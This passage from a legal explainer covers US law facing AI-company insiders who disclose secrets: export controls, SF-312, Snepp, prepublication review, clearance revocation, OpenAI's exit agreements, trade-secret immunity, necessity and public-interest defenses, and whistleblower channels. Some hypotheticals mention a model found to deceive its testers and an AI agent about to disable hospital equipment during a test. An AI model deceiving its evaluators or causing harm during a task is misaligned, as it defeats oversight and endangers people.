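The safety evaluation is the least likely of the three to break export law. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A finding that the model deceived its testers doesn't meet that definition, but an appendix containing the model's working instructions for making a nerve agent might. The Harvard Law Review essay reports a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they are necessary to develop an item that the EAR already regulate. The employee would avoid that problem by describing the answers without reproducing them.

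Now suppose the company receives a letter like Anthropic's, and she knows about it. Giving the weights to her colleague or the journalist without a license could be a crime. Publishing them would still seem to take them outside the EAR, but that argument is untested, and she could face up to 20 years in prison if it failed. The training code might not be affected, since Lutnick's letter named only the models. Export controls would normally still not apply to the evaluation.

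The answers change most if the company built the model to guide an attack drone. The weights and much of the code would then probably be technical data under the ITAR, and so would any part of the evaluation that explains how the guidance works or fails. She would need a license to share this material with the colleague or the journalist, and the State Department would say she also needed approval to publish it. A bare statement that the drone's software had failed a safety test would probably be too general to count as technical data.

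## What can happen to a discloser without a prosecution?

An AI insider who discloses a secret can lose her job, her security clearance and any money she earned from the disclosure, even if no prosecutor charges her. Neither the government nor her company has to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt to impose these losses. The government relies mainly on its nondisclosure agreement, SF-312, and its power over clearances. The company relies on its contracts, trade-secret law and sometimes the shares it has given her.

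### SF-312

A contractor's engineer signs the same SF-312 as a government official. She promises to "never divulge" classified information unless she has verified that the recipient is authorized or she has written permission. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorized official before disclosing it. The duty lasts for life unless the government releases her in writing.

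Under the agreement, the insider also assigns to the government whatever she earns by disclosing classified information in breach of it, such as a book advance or speaking fees. This doesn't affect someone who gives a document to a newspaper for free. But the government can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure, and she can lose her clearance and her job for a breach.

In 2013 the Director of National Intelligence issued a new version of the nondisclosure form with two added paragraphs on whistleblowing (ClearanceJobs 2013). The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 requires government nondisclosure agreements to carry such a notice. It tells signers that the agreement does not override their rights to communicate with Congress or to report certain matters to an inspector general, including violations of law and any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.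 A dangerous AI model could fit that description. But the notice only preserves rights that signers have under other laws, and none of those rights covers giving classified information to the press.

### Snepp v. United States

The U.S. Supreme Court greatly strengthened the government's claim on earnings in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp was a CIA analyst in Saigon and one of the last Americans to leave, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States*. When he joined the CIA in 1968, he promised not to disclose classified information and not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it for approval. The trial court found that he had deliberately misled officials into believing he would submit it.

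The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. The Court held that Snepp had still broken his duty by skipping the review, because the CIA knows better than a former employee which details might expose a source. The agency's director had also testified that some foreign sources had stopped working with the CIA and others were nervous, partly because of books like Snepp's.

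The Court imposed a constructive trust, so Snepp had to hand over his profits from the book as if he had earned them on the government's behalf. He had already received about $60,000. The appeals court had allowed only nominal damages, plus punitive damages if the government could persuade a jury. The Supreme Court thought that nominal damages would deter nobody and that a jury trial might force the CIA to reveal the secrets it wanted to protect. The Court also left in place an order that he submit his future writings for review.

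Justice Stevens and two colleagues dissented, arguing that no statute or contract authorized the trust and that a book without secrets had not harmed the confidentiality the agreement was meant to protect. According to an article on the CIA's website, Snepp's lawyers had not briefed the question of a trust because the government had raised it only conditionally. These are serious objections, but courts still follow the decision. In 2020 a federal judge awarded the government more than $5 million from Edward Snowden's book and speeches.

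An AI engineer who has signed only SF-312 is in a better position than Snepp was. SF-312 does not require her to submit everything she writes about an agency for review, and it lets the government claim only earnings from disclosing classified information. But if she works with sensitive compartmented information, the most restricted category of intelligence, she must also sign Form 4414. That form requires her to submit any writing, even fiction, that contains such information or that she has reason to believe derives from it. If she skips that review, the government can rely on *Snepp*.

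### Prepublication review today

The review rules that apply to an insider usually depend on which agency sponsored their access. The intelligence agencies share a July 2024 directive that covers contractors as well as officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025) reproduces and explains it. The directive probably applies to company staff whom the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, clears to see classified benchmark results. An engineer who supports a model on an ordinary military network would more likely follow the Pentagon's rules.

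Under the directive, she must submit material that an informed person with access "might reasonably deem" to contain or derive from classified intelligence. The clarification exempts writing that could not reasonably be thought to do so. She would not normally have to submit a blog post about her company's published research. But if she has seen secret tests of a model the post discusses, an informed official might suspect that her remarks about its hacking skills come from those tests.

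She must submit a draft for review before she shows it to anyone without access, including an editor, a co-author or her own lawyer. The duty also covers speeches, résumés and social media posts. The agency should try to finish within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book, and to decide an appeal within another 30 business days. Short, urgent pieces should go faster. The agency faces no penalty for being late. If an engineer wants to warn the public about a model that her company will release next week, even a review that finishes on time could take too long.

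An intelligence agency that approves a text is not allowed to punish the author later for publishing it, but its approval does not bind the Justice Department. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* welcomes the directive's narrower standard but calls the lack of firm deadlines a "fatal flaw," because officials can block an embarrassing text by waiting. It cites John Bolton's memoir. A career reviewer spent hundreds of hours checking the book and found no classified information, but a political appointee with no experience in prepublication review then began a second review. The directive says reviews must be free of political bias but doesn't bar political appointees from conducting them.

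In *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (Fourth Circuit, 2021), five former officials and service members challenged the prepublication review systems of the CIA, the Pentagon and two other agencies. One of them, Melvin Goodman, had waited eleven months for the CIA to review his book *Whistleblower at the CIA*. Another, Richard Immerman, appealed the cuts to his history of the agency and recovered about 80 percent of the deleted text, which suggests that the first reviewers had cut far too much.

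The court accepted that the rules discouraged the plaintiffs from writing but still ruled against them. Following *Snepp*, it asked only whether the rules were a reasonable way to protect secrets. It compared the system to a funnel, in which authors must submit a lot so that reviewers can find the little that needs removing. It also rejected the argument that authors should be free to repeat facts already in public, reasoning that a former official who repeats a rumor makes it more credible.

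The plaintiffs had challenged the rules as a whole, so the court did not decide whether any particular delay was too long. An author can still sue over a specific cut or delay. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 23, 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

### Losing a clearance

For most cleared staff, losing the clearance is a more immediate threat than losing book royalties. An agency can suspend a person's access before deciding whether she did anything wrong. Her employer must then take her off classified work, and it may have no other job for her. If the agency revokes the clearance, she cannot do classified work for any other contractor either. She may have to wait a year before applying again and would need an employer to sponsor her.

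An AI engineer who loses her clearance can usually still find a job, because most frontier AI work is unclassified. But if the government took over the leading laboratories or moved their most advanced work into secure facilities, officials could shut an engineer out of the whole field by withdrawing her clearance.

She would have little chance of getting a court to reverse the decision, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base that repaired nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his past drinking problems and his failure to disclose some convictions. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

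The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether the denial was justified. Justice Blackmun wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance. Officials may grant one only when it is "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubts count against the employee. He described the decision as a prediction about a person's future behavior, which outsiders lack the expertise to make.

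*Egan* was about what one board could do under one statute. Fisher argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) that the Court strayed from that question into the President's constitutional powers, and that officials have since cited the case for far more than it decided. Lower courts have nevertheless applied it widely. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), a woman argued that the Defense Department had revoked her clearance without due process. The trial court found that it had no power to review the decision, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where most of the leading AI companies are.

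It is less clear whether a court may hear a claim that the government revoked a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, such as punishing lawful speech. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls this question a "recurring source of confusion." In December 2025 a trial judge in Washington temporarily blocked the revocation of Mark Zaid's clearance. Zaid is a lawyer for whistleblowers, and President Trump had singled him out by name. The judge left agencies free to revoke the clearance through their normal procedures.

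In clearance proceedings, an executive order lets most contractor staff outside the intelligence agencies question the witnesses against them, according to ClearanceJobs. Other rules bar agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, but a leak to a newspaper is not protected.

### What the company can do

A company can act faster than the government. Besides the usual confidentiality agreement, it may have a non-disparagement clause, which forbids even criticism based only on public facts. If the company wins a trade-secret suit and the theft was willful and malicious, a court can award extra damages of up to twice the ordinary compensation.

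Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to arbitration, where an arbitrator usually decides the case out of public view. An employee dismissed for reporting a danger might win, but the public might never learn about it.

Staff at AI companies often have much of their wealth in company shares. An employee normally owns her shares once they have vested, meaning she has worked long enough to earn them, but a private company can still restrict when and to whom she may sell them. OpenAI's exit agreements showed how much pressure a company can exert this way.

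### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance and forecasting researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence in the company's approach to safety. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement on leaving and expected to lose vested equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Press estimates put the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, tells his story in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

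On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticizing the company. Staff could not mention that the agreements existed. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said he had not known about the clause that let the company take back equity. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI told former staff that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides, and said it would drop the terms from its standard exit agreements.

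On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of AI risks, to create anonymous reporting channels, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements had illegally discouraged reports to regulators. The public does not know whether the commission acted.

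Some companies have changed their practices since then. Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026, but AIWI doubts that the policy's promise not to retaliate is legally binding. AIWI also reports that only Anthropic got full marks in a January 2026 industry safety index for stating that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

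The law on such agreements did not change when OpenAI abandoned them. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that another AI company could still propose similar terms. They think a court might refuse to enforce the terms against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could silence her anyway. They support a bill in Congress that would stop employees from signing away whistleblower rights.

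### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives immunity to people who confidentially report suspected violations of law to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The immunity covers civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. An employee may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she can share the secret with her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any document containing it is filed under seal.

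The law also covers contractors and consultants. Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that does. A company that does neither cannot collect the extra damages or its legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret suit.

The Right to Warn letter objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and this immunity has the same limit. It doesn't cover reports to the press or excuse someone who broke into a computer system to get the evidence. It also doesn't expressly rule out a claim for breach of contract.

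The immunity may not protect a discloser from being sued either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start because the court did not yet know enough about what he had taken and why.

### When the company becomes a cleared contractor

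Suppose an engineer has signed her company's confidentiality agreement and owns vested shares. The company then becomes a cleared contractor, and she obtains a clearance and signs SF-312. Her old agreement stays in force, so she now owes separate duties to the company and the government.

A cleared employee could lose her clearance for leaking an unclassified company document. The government's 2017 guidelines for clearance decisions count mishandling a company's proprietary information against an employee, as well as mishandling classified information. The industrial security rules also require the company to report information that casts doubt on a cleared employee's reliability. In *Becker v. Philco Corp.* (1967), a federal appeals court held that employees could not sue a contractor for defamation over such reports.

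A company that wants to silence a critic could abuse its duty to report security concerns by presenting her objections as one. If the government then revokes her clearance, the company can dismiss her because she no longer qualifies for the job. *Egan* would make it hard for her to challenge the revocation itself, though she might still show that the company's report was retaliation.

She can also benefit from her employer's government work. Since 2015, Congress has used spending laws to bar agencies from contracting with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to authorized federal investigators. The table shows how the two sets of penalties would apply to her.

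| What she does | Company's response | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a newspaper about an unclassified company test | Can dismiss her and claim breach of contract | Can review her clearance |
| Reports a suspected crime in confidence to a state attorney general, including trade secrets but nothing classified | Has no valid trade-secret claim; risks a retaliation suit if it dismisses her | Normally none |
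| Tells an uncleared board member a classified test result | Must report her; can dismiss her | Can revoke her clearance and prosecute |
| Sells a memoir without a required review, though it contains no secrets | Can sue if the book breaks her contract | Can claim her earnings and review any clearance she still holds |

If an insider leaves, the company can release her from its own agreements, as OpenAI did with its former staff, but only the government can release her from SF-312.

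## Is it a defense that the secret conceals a crime or an abuse?

Under current US law, an AI insider charged with disclosing a secret cannot avoid conviction just by proving that the secret concealed a crime. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal a crime, but courts do not treat a violation as a defense. Mulligan and Elsea (2023) told Congress in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* that some prosecutions of self-described whistleblowers had failed, but that no one had been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure. A secret program's illegality can still help the insider indirectly, by weakening the prosecution's evidence or persuading a judge to give a lighter sentence.

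### The ban and its history

Section 1.7 of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) forbids officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. They also may not do so to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection.

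President Nixon's order of March 1972, signed nine months after newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers, barred officials from using classification to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, but did not mention crimes. In 1978, after Watergate and congressional inquiries into illegal spying by the intelligence agencies, President Carter barred officials from using it to hide "violations of law" as well. President Reagan's 1982 order and President Clinton's 1995 order kept that addition. President Obama's order extended the ban to keeping information classified, or failing to declassify it, for one of the forbidden reasons.

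The words "in order to" in the ban make the official's purpose decisive, whatever the document contains. An official can validly classify a report on an illegal program if his purpose is to protect an intelligence method the report describes. The order does not cover cases where he also wants to hide the crime, and officials rarely write down an improper purpose.

For AI, the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment may matter more than the ban on classifying it to conceal crimes, because a model can fail a safety test without anyone breaking a law. Neither ban covers Restricted Data, although the Energy Department's regulations contain a similar one.

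### Why a breach of the ban is not a defense

Since the order creates no enforceable rights, a defendant cannot get the charges dismissed merely by showing that an official violated section 1.7. Her defense has to come from the criminal statute.

Arguing that information was improperly classified does little to help a defendant charged under section 793 of the Espionage Act, because the section does not depend on classification. Overclassification matters only as evidence, for example if a defense expert testifies that a document marked Secret contains nothing harmful. But Mulligan and Elsea observe that courts seem to defer to the executive branch on what counts as national defense information. Disclosing a program can also be harmful even if the program is illegal, since a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from the details of an unlawful surveillance system.

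Other statutes depend on whether information is classified, and defendants have argued that the classification must be proper. Irvin Scarbeck, a diplomat at the US embassy in Warsaw, made this argument after Polish security police photographed him with his lover and blackmailed him into handing over embassy dispatches. A jury convicted him under a 1950 law that forbids federal employees to give classified information to foreign agents. The D.C. Circuit held in *Scarbeck v. United States* (1963) that a superior's classification binds an employee who knows about it. The judges feared that otherwise the employee's trial would become "a trial of the superior," and the government might have to drop the case or reveal more secrets. They thought an employee who doubts a classification should ask his superiors to reconsider it.

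The *Scarbeck* court distinguished the 1950 law from the Espionage Act, which applies to everyone and leaves the jury to decide whether information relates to the national defense. Its ruling therefore does not prevent an AI insider charged under section 793 from disputing that her document was sensitive.

This defense is harder to make under Section 798, which covers codes and communications intelligence. The section defines classified information as information that an agency has restricted "for reasons of national security." A defendant could argue that this excludes anything an agency restricted to hide a crime. Christopher Boyce, who worked for the private contractor TRW and conspired with a friend who sold secret documents to the Soviet Union, made a similar argument in *U.S. v. Boyce* (9th Cir. 1979). The court held that the fact of classification was enough, whether or not the classification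 was proper. That precedent binds federal trial courts in California.

In both Boyce and Scarbeck, the court's reasoning about classification did not depend on the defendant's motive. A judge might still have more sympathy for an engineer who exposed a crime through a newspaper than for Boyce, who sold secrets, or Scarbeck, who gave in to blackmail.

The order's own penalties are a partial exception. Section 5.5 lets agencies punish people who disclose "properly classified" information, so an employee who faces only suspension or dismissal can argue that the information she disclosed was not properly classified. That argument is much less useful if the agency revokes her clearance, since courts will rarely review a revocation.

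### What the jury hears

Prosecutors usually try to stop jurors from hearing why the accused acted. Daniel Ellsberg said the judge at his 1973 trial did not let him explain why he had copied the Pentagon Papers. The judge later dismissed the charges because of government misconduct. ClearanceJobs' *Whistleblower or Spy* (2019) reports that prosecutors asked the court to exclude any mention of good motive in the case of Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst accused of giving a reporter documents about drone strikes. They argued that motive was immaterial to guilt. Hale pleaded guilty in 2021, so no jury heard the case, and a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

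The prosecutors' argument follows from the meaning of "willful." A person can know that a disclosure is illegal and still believe it is right. In the case of Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, they went further and argued that his belief in widespread overclassification would be "incriminatory" because it suggested that he had broken the rules deliberately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Overclassification is "Irrelevant," Drake Prosecutors Say*.

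Judge Richard Bennett disagreed in part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Hears Pre-Trial Motions in Thomas Drake Leak Case* reports that he let Drake present evidence of whistleblowing because it bore on whether Drake intended to break the law. An AI engineer could cite this ruling, but it is only one trial judge's view. According to the hearing transcript in *United States of America v. Thomas Andrews Drake* (2011), Bennett also stressed that Drake's was "a retention case," not a disclosure case.

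The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 then determines which secrets can be used at trial. Congress passed it to limit "graymail," in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors drop the case. The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets* is a guide to the Act for judges. The main steps are:

1. The accused tells prosecutors before trial which classified information she expects to use.
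2. The judge holds a hearing, usually closed to the public, and decides whether each item is relevant and admissible.
3. Prosecutors can offer to replace an admissible item with an unclassified summary or an admission of the facts. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves her substantially as able to defend herself.
4. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss some or all of the charges.

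The government can appeal the judge's rulings before trial. In *United States v. Zettl*, prosecutors charged Bernie Zettl in 1985 under sections 641 and 798, and the trial judge found many classified documents relevant to his defense. The appeals court held that the documents still in dispute were not relevant and vacated the judge's order.

If the law does not make a program's legality an element of the crime or a defense, the judge will probably exclude the documents that prove the program was illegal as irrelevant. The jury might then convict an engineer without learning what her disclosure exposed. But the Act can also hurt the prosecution, as it did in Drake's case.

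### Thomas Drake and the Leonard complaint

Drake believed that the National Security Agency was wasting money and mismanaging major intelligence programs, and he gave information to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. In April 2010, a grand jury indicted him on ten counts. Five were for illegally keeping defense documents, and the others were for obstruction and false statements. He faced up to 35 years in prison.

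One of the five documents was an internal email titled "What a Success." Prosecutors said it was classified Secret because it revealed technical details of the agency's capabilities and level of effort. William Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office, volunteered as an expert witness for the defense. He found no technical details in the email, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense, Critique of NSA Classification Action Released*. He considered it a message to encourage staff, and one that mentioned only unclassified program nicknames. About three months after the indictment, the agency changed its rules so that the email no longer needed classification, but prosecutors did not tell Drake's lawyers until March 2011.

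The case collapsed shortly before trial. The blog emptywheel's reconstruction suggests that Bennett ordered the government to describe the technology in its evidence more explicitly so that Drake could defend himself. Prosecutors withdrew several documents instead. On June 9, 2011, Drake accepted a plea deal for a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer, according to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*. Bennett sentenced him to a year of probation and community service and called the government's handling of the case "unconscionable."

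Drake avoided prison largely because the government did not want to reveal more about its evidence. No court decided whether the email's classification was improper or whether he was right about the agency's programs. An AI insider could benefit in the same way if prosecutors needed to explain a secret test or military system to the jury. She could not count on it, because prosecutors could choose charges or documents that required less explanation.

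In July 2011, Leonard asked his old office to find out whether officials had willfully classified the email in violation of the order. He wrote that in more than 34 years of government service he had never seen "a more willful example." The order lets anyone make such a complaint, and it allows the same sanctions for wrongful classification as for unauthorized disclosure.

The office's new director, John Fitzpatrick, rejected the complaint 17 months later. *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed* (Aftergood, 2013) reports that Fitzpatrick found no violation and said he had no authority over decisions to prosecute. Leonard replied that the original classification had been improper but "reflexive." He objected mainly to senior officials' later decision to build a felony case on it. He also pointed out that the government had never punished any official for abusing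 the power to classify.

Leonard's complaint led to no sanction, though it put a detailed criticism from a former head of the oversight system on the public record. He had not accused the agency of classifying the email to hide a crime, so the dispute did not directly test the ban on concealment. But an office that would not fault the classification of a harmless email would be even less likely to fault the classification of a sensitive document about an illegal program.

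### Challenges without a prosecution

Internal challenges under section 1.8 of the order sometimes succeed. In fiscal year 2014, agencies overturned the classification at least partly in 355 of 813 formal challenges, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's report for that year. The figures do not show how many cases involved concealed crimes, and many may have concerned only the level of classification.

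If the agency rejects an insider's challenge, she can appeal to a panel with members from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified in the meantime. If the President approved the illegal program, he would therefore make the final decision. This procedure does not cover drafts that an author must submit for prepublication review.

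The Freedom of Information Act lets the public test a classification in court. An agency can withhold secrets only if they are "in fact properly classified," according to the text reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. A judge can examine the documents privately to check.

When someone sues for classified records, judges usually defer to the agency. In *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (1979), the D.C. Circuit sided with the agency, relying partly on sworn statements that the plaintiffs' lawyers could not see. In 2012, an appeals court in New York rejected the American Civil Liberties Union's argument that the CIA could not withhold records of waterboarding as an intelligence method after the President had declared the practice illegal. These suits do produce documents, often because agencies release some before the judge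 rules. But a victory only makes the agency release a record, and does not excuse someone who has already leaked it.

Authors have had slightly more success when they sue over cuts to their work. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA official, had signed a secrecy agreement before he wrote about the agency. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit let the CIA block only classified information that it had not already made public. The agency then demanded many cuts to his book. The trial judge rejected most of them because he suspected officials had classified some passages only after reading the manuscript. In *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby* (1975), the appeals court vacated his decision and told him to presume that officials had done their duty. An AI researcher who sues before publishing can therefore make the government defend a classification without risking prison, but that presumption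 puts her at a disadvantage.

### Necessity

A defendant who raises the necessity defense argues that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm. She normally has to show that the harm was imminent, that she reasonably expected her act to prevent it, and that she had no legal alternative. A motorist who drives without a license to get a dying passenger to a hospital might qualify.

A leak to a newspaper rarely meets these conditions. Prosecutors can point to an inspector general or a congressional committee as a legal alternative, even if that route was unlikely to work. Publication also prevents harm only if voters, judges or officials react to it. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected the defense for protesters who had disrupted a tax office over US policy in El Salvador, partly because the protest could not itself change the policy. In 2001, the Supreme Court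 called it an open question whether federal courts may recognize a necessity defense that Congress has not enacted.

Prosecutors in Drake's case asked Bennett in advance to exclude evidence of necessity, as the title of the Knight Institute's *Gov't Mot. in Lim. re* (2011) indicates. Such a motion is effective because a judge who finds one of the conditions for necessity missing can keep the whole defense from the jury.

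AI could produce a stronger necessity defense than past leaks have. Suppose a secret hacking test goes wrong and an AI agent is about to shut down a hospital's equipment. An engineer who cannot reach anyone in authority calls the hospital and tells staff to disconnect its network. The harm is imminent, and her warning can prevent it directly. She would have a much weaker claim if she gave the test report to a reporter a month later.

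### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects publishers much better than it protects their sources. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host could not be punished for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call on a public issue, because he played no part in the recording. That reasoning does not help the person who broke the law to obtain the information.

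The Fourth Circuit rejected a free-speech defense in *Morison* (1988), although two of the three judges wrote separately that the First Amendment issues were substantial. Bennett relied heavily on that decision when he upheld the Espionage Act in Drake's case. Prosecutors went further in the case of Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor accused of leaking to a reporter, arguing that his speech was "wholly unprotected." The trial judge let the charges stand, and Kim pleaded guilty in 2014.

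Courts have mainly reasoned that people with access to secrets accept a duty to keep them. The best counterargument is that the government has no legitimate interest in hiding its own crimes. But it often has a legitimate interest in hiding the methods used to commit them, and the same document may reveal both. The counterargument would be strongest for an uncleared employee who disclosed that an illegal program existed without revealing how it worked. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects such an employee from prosecution.

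### Proposals for a public-interest defense

Reformers want Congress to adopt a public-interest defense, which would let a defendant argue that the public benefit of the disclosure outweighed the harm. In 2014, Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler proposed a detailed version that would protect someone who reasonably believed she was exposing a substantial violation of law or a serious systemic failure. She would also have to limit the harm and choose a channel likely to bring the matter to public attention.

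In 2022, Representative Rashida Tlaib proposed changing the Espionage Act through the annual defense bill. Her amendment would have required prosecutors to prove specific intent to injure the United States or help a foreign power, let defendants testify about their purpose, and added a public-interest defense. The House did not adopt it. Other bills have mainly sought to protect journalists and people who inform Congress. As of December 2026, Congress appears not to have enacted a public-interest defense.

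Canada allows this defense for people permanently bound to secrecy. The accused must have acted to expose a crime by an official, and the public interest in disclosure must outweigh the interest in secrecy. Before disclosing, she must usually have told a senior official and then an oversight body, unless she needed to speak out to prevent death or serious injury. This is a useful model for the United States because it gives agencies a chance to act without letting them block disclosure forever.

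The main objection to a public-interest defense is that an individual cannot judge how much harm a release would do. She may see only one part of a program and not know that a detail would identify a source or reveal another operation. The objection is especially strong for AI because an engineer may understand a model's dangers better than the official who classified it, but may not know what a foreign government could do with her evidence.

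Supporters can reply that the defense would leave the final judgment to a court, which could hear from the government's experts under the existing rules for classified evidence. The insider would still risk prison if she judged wrongly, so she would have reason to be careful. Officials can also misjudge harm, as the Drake email suggests. A court could deny the defense to someone who copied thousands of files without reading them but allow it for someone who disclosed one page.

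These replies seem persuasive when an insider releases only narrow evidence that officials broke the law. They are weaker when the insider thinks a lawful program is too dangerous, because the jury would have to decide a disputed question of policy or science. Congress could avoid this problem by limiting the defense to crimes, but that would exclude many AI dangers, since few laws specifically forbid a company or agency to run a dangerous model.

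### Example: an illegal surveillance program

An engineer with a security clearance at an AI company adapts a model for an intelligence agency. She learns that the agency is using it to search Americans' private messages without the court orders the law requires. She gives a newspaper a copy of a memo, classified Secret, that describes the searches and records a government lawyer's warning that they are illegal.

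| Possible charge | Would the program's illegality excuse her? | Her better argument |
|---|---|---|
| Section 793(d) | No | The memo reveals a violation of law but nothing useful to an enemy |
| Section 798 | No | The memo does not concern communications intelligence |
| Section 1924, if she took a copy home | Probably not | She did not intend to keep it there |

Her argument against section 793(d) is plausible if the memo describes the searches only in general terms, but much weaker if it explains how the agency collects the messages. A memo about intercepted messages could easily fall under section 798, where her argument would fail.

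Suppose a second memo proves that an official classified the first one to hide the searches from Congress. The official has broken section 1.7, and his agency could punish him. The engineer's lawyer might use the second memo to question a government witness who claims that the disclosure was damaging. But the second memo would not give the engineer a complete defense, because the first could still relate to the national defense. If the second memo is also classified, the judge would first have to decide whether the jury can see it.

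The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment would raise the same problems if an official hid a poor score that a model received in the classified benchmarking the White House ordered in June 2026. An insider who disclosed the score would be easier to defend in court if it revealed no exploitable weakness, because the prosecution would struggle to show any damage.

If the engineer is convicted, the judge may still consider her motive and the actual harm at sentencing. A later court ruling that the program was illegal would not automatically help her. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit found that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013, had violated the law, but the criminal charges against him remained.

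## Whom can a cleared AI employee lawfully tell?

A cleared AI employee can lawfully report classified wrongdoing to a supervisor who has access to the same information, to an inspector general whose staff have the right clearances and, by a narrower route, to Congress. No US law lets her tell a journalist. Whether the law protects her job afterwards depends on who employs her and which agency her company works for. Most contractor staff can eventually take a retaliation claim to a jury, but staff on intelligence contracts generally cannot.

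### The routes by employer

*Prohibited personnel practices* (5 U.S.C. 2302) protects civilian government employees who test models. 10 U.S.C. 4701 protects the staff of Pentagon and NASA contractors, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 protects the staff of most other federal contractors. Intelligence staff and contractors have a separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, and Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in 2012 to forbid retaliation inside the intelligence agencies and retaliation against anyone through their security clearance. Energy Department contractors also have their own program.

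| Employer | Protected recipients | Classified content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agency | Anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release; otherwise mainly an inspector general or the Special Counsel | Congress may receive it only if a non-intelligence agency classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods | Special Counsel, then an administrative board, then an appeals court; no jury |
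| Pentagon or NASA contractor | Members and committees of Congress; inspectors general; the Government Accountability Office; contract officials; law enforcement; courts and grand juries; company staff who handle misconduct | No new right to disclose it | Inspector general, then the agency head, then a federal court with a jury |
| Most other federal contractors | Same | Same | Same |
| Intelligence agency or its contractor | The Director of National Intelligence; inspectors general; supervisors; the congressional intelligence committees and their members | Only through authorized channels | Inspector general, then a panel of three inspectors general; no court |

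The protected subjects are similar in all four rows: violations of law, serious mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." In each case the employee needs only a reasonable belief that her information is evidence of one of these, so she can be protected even if she is wrong.

The Special Counsel in the first row runs an independent office that investigates retaliation against federal employees. That row also contains the only protection for disclosures to the press. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency was cutting marshals from long flights. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the law protected him because an agency regulation, but no statute, had forbidden the disclosure. A government tester who gave a newspaper an AI company's unclassified test results would have a harder case,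 since section 1905 of the criminal code forbids officials to reveal company secrets.

### How a contractor's claim works

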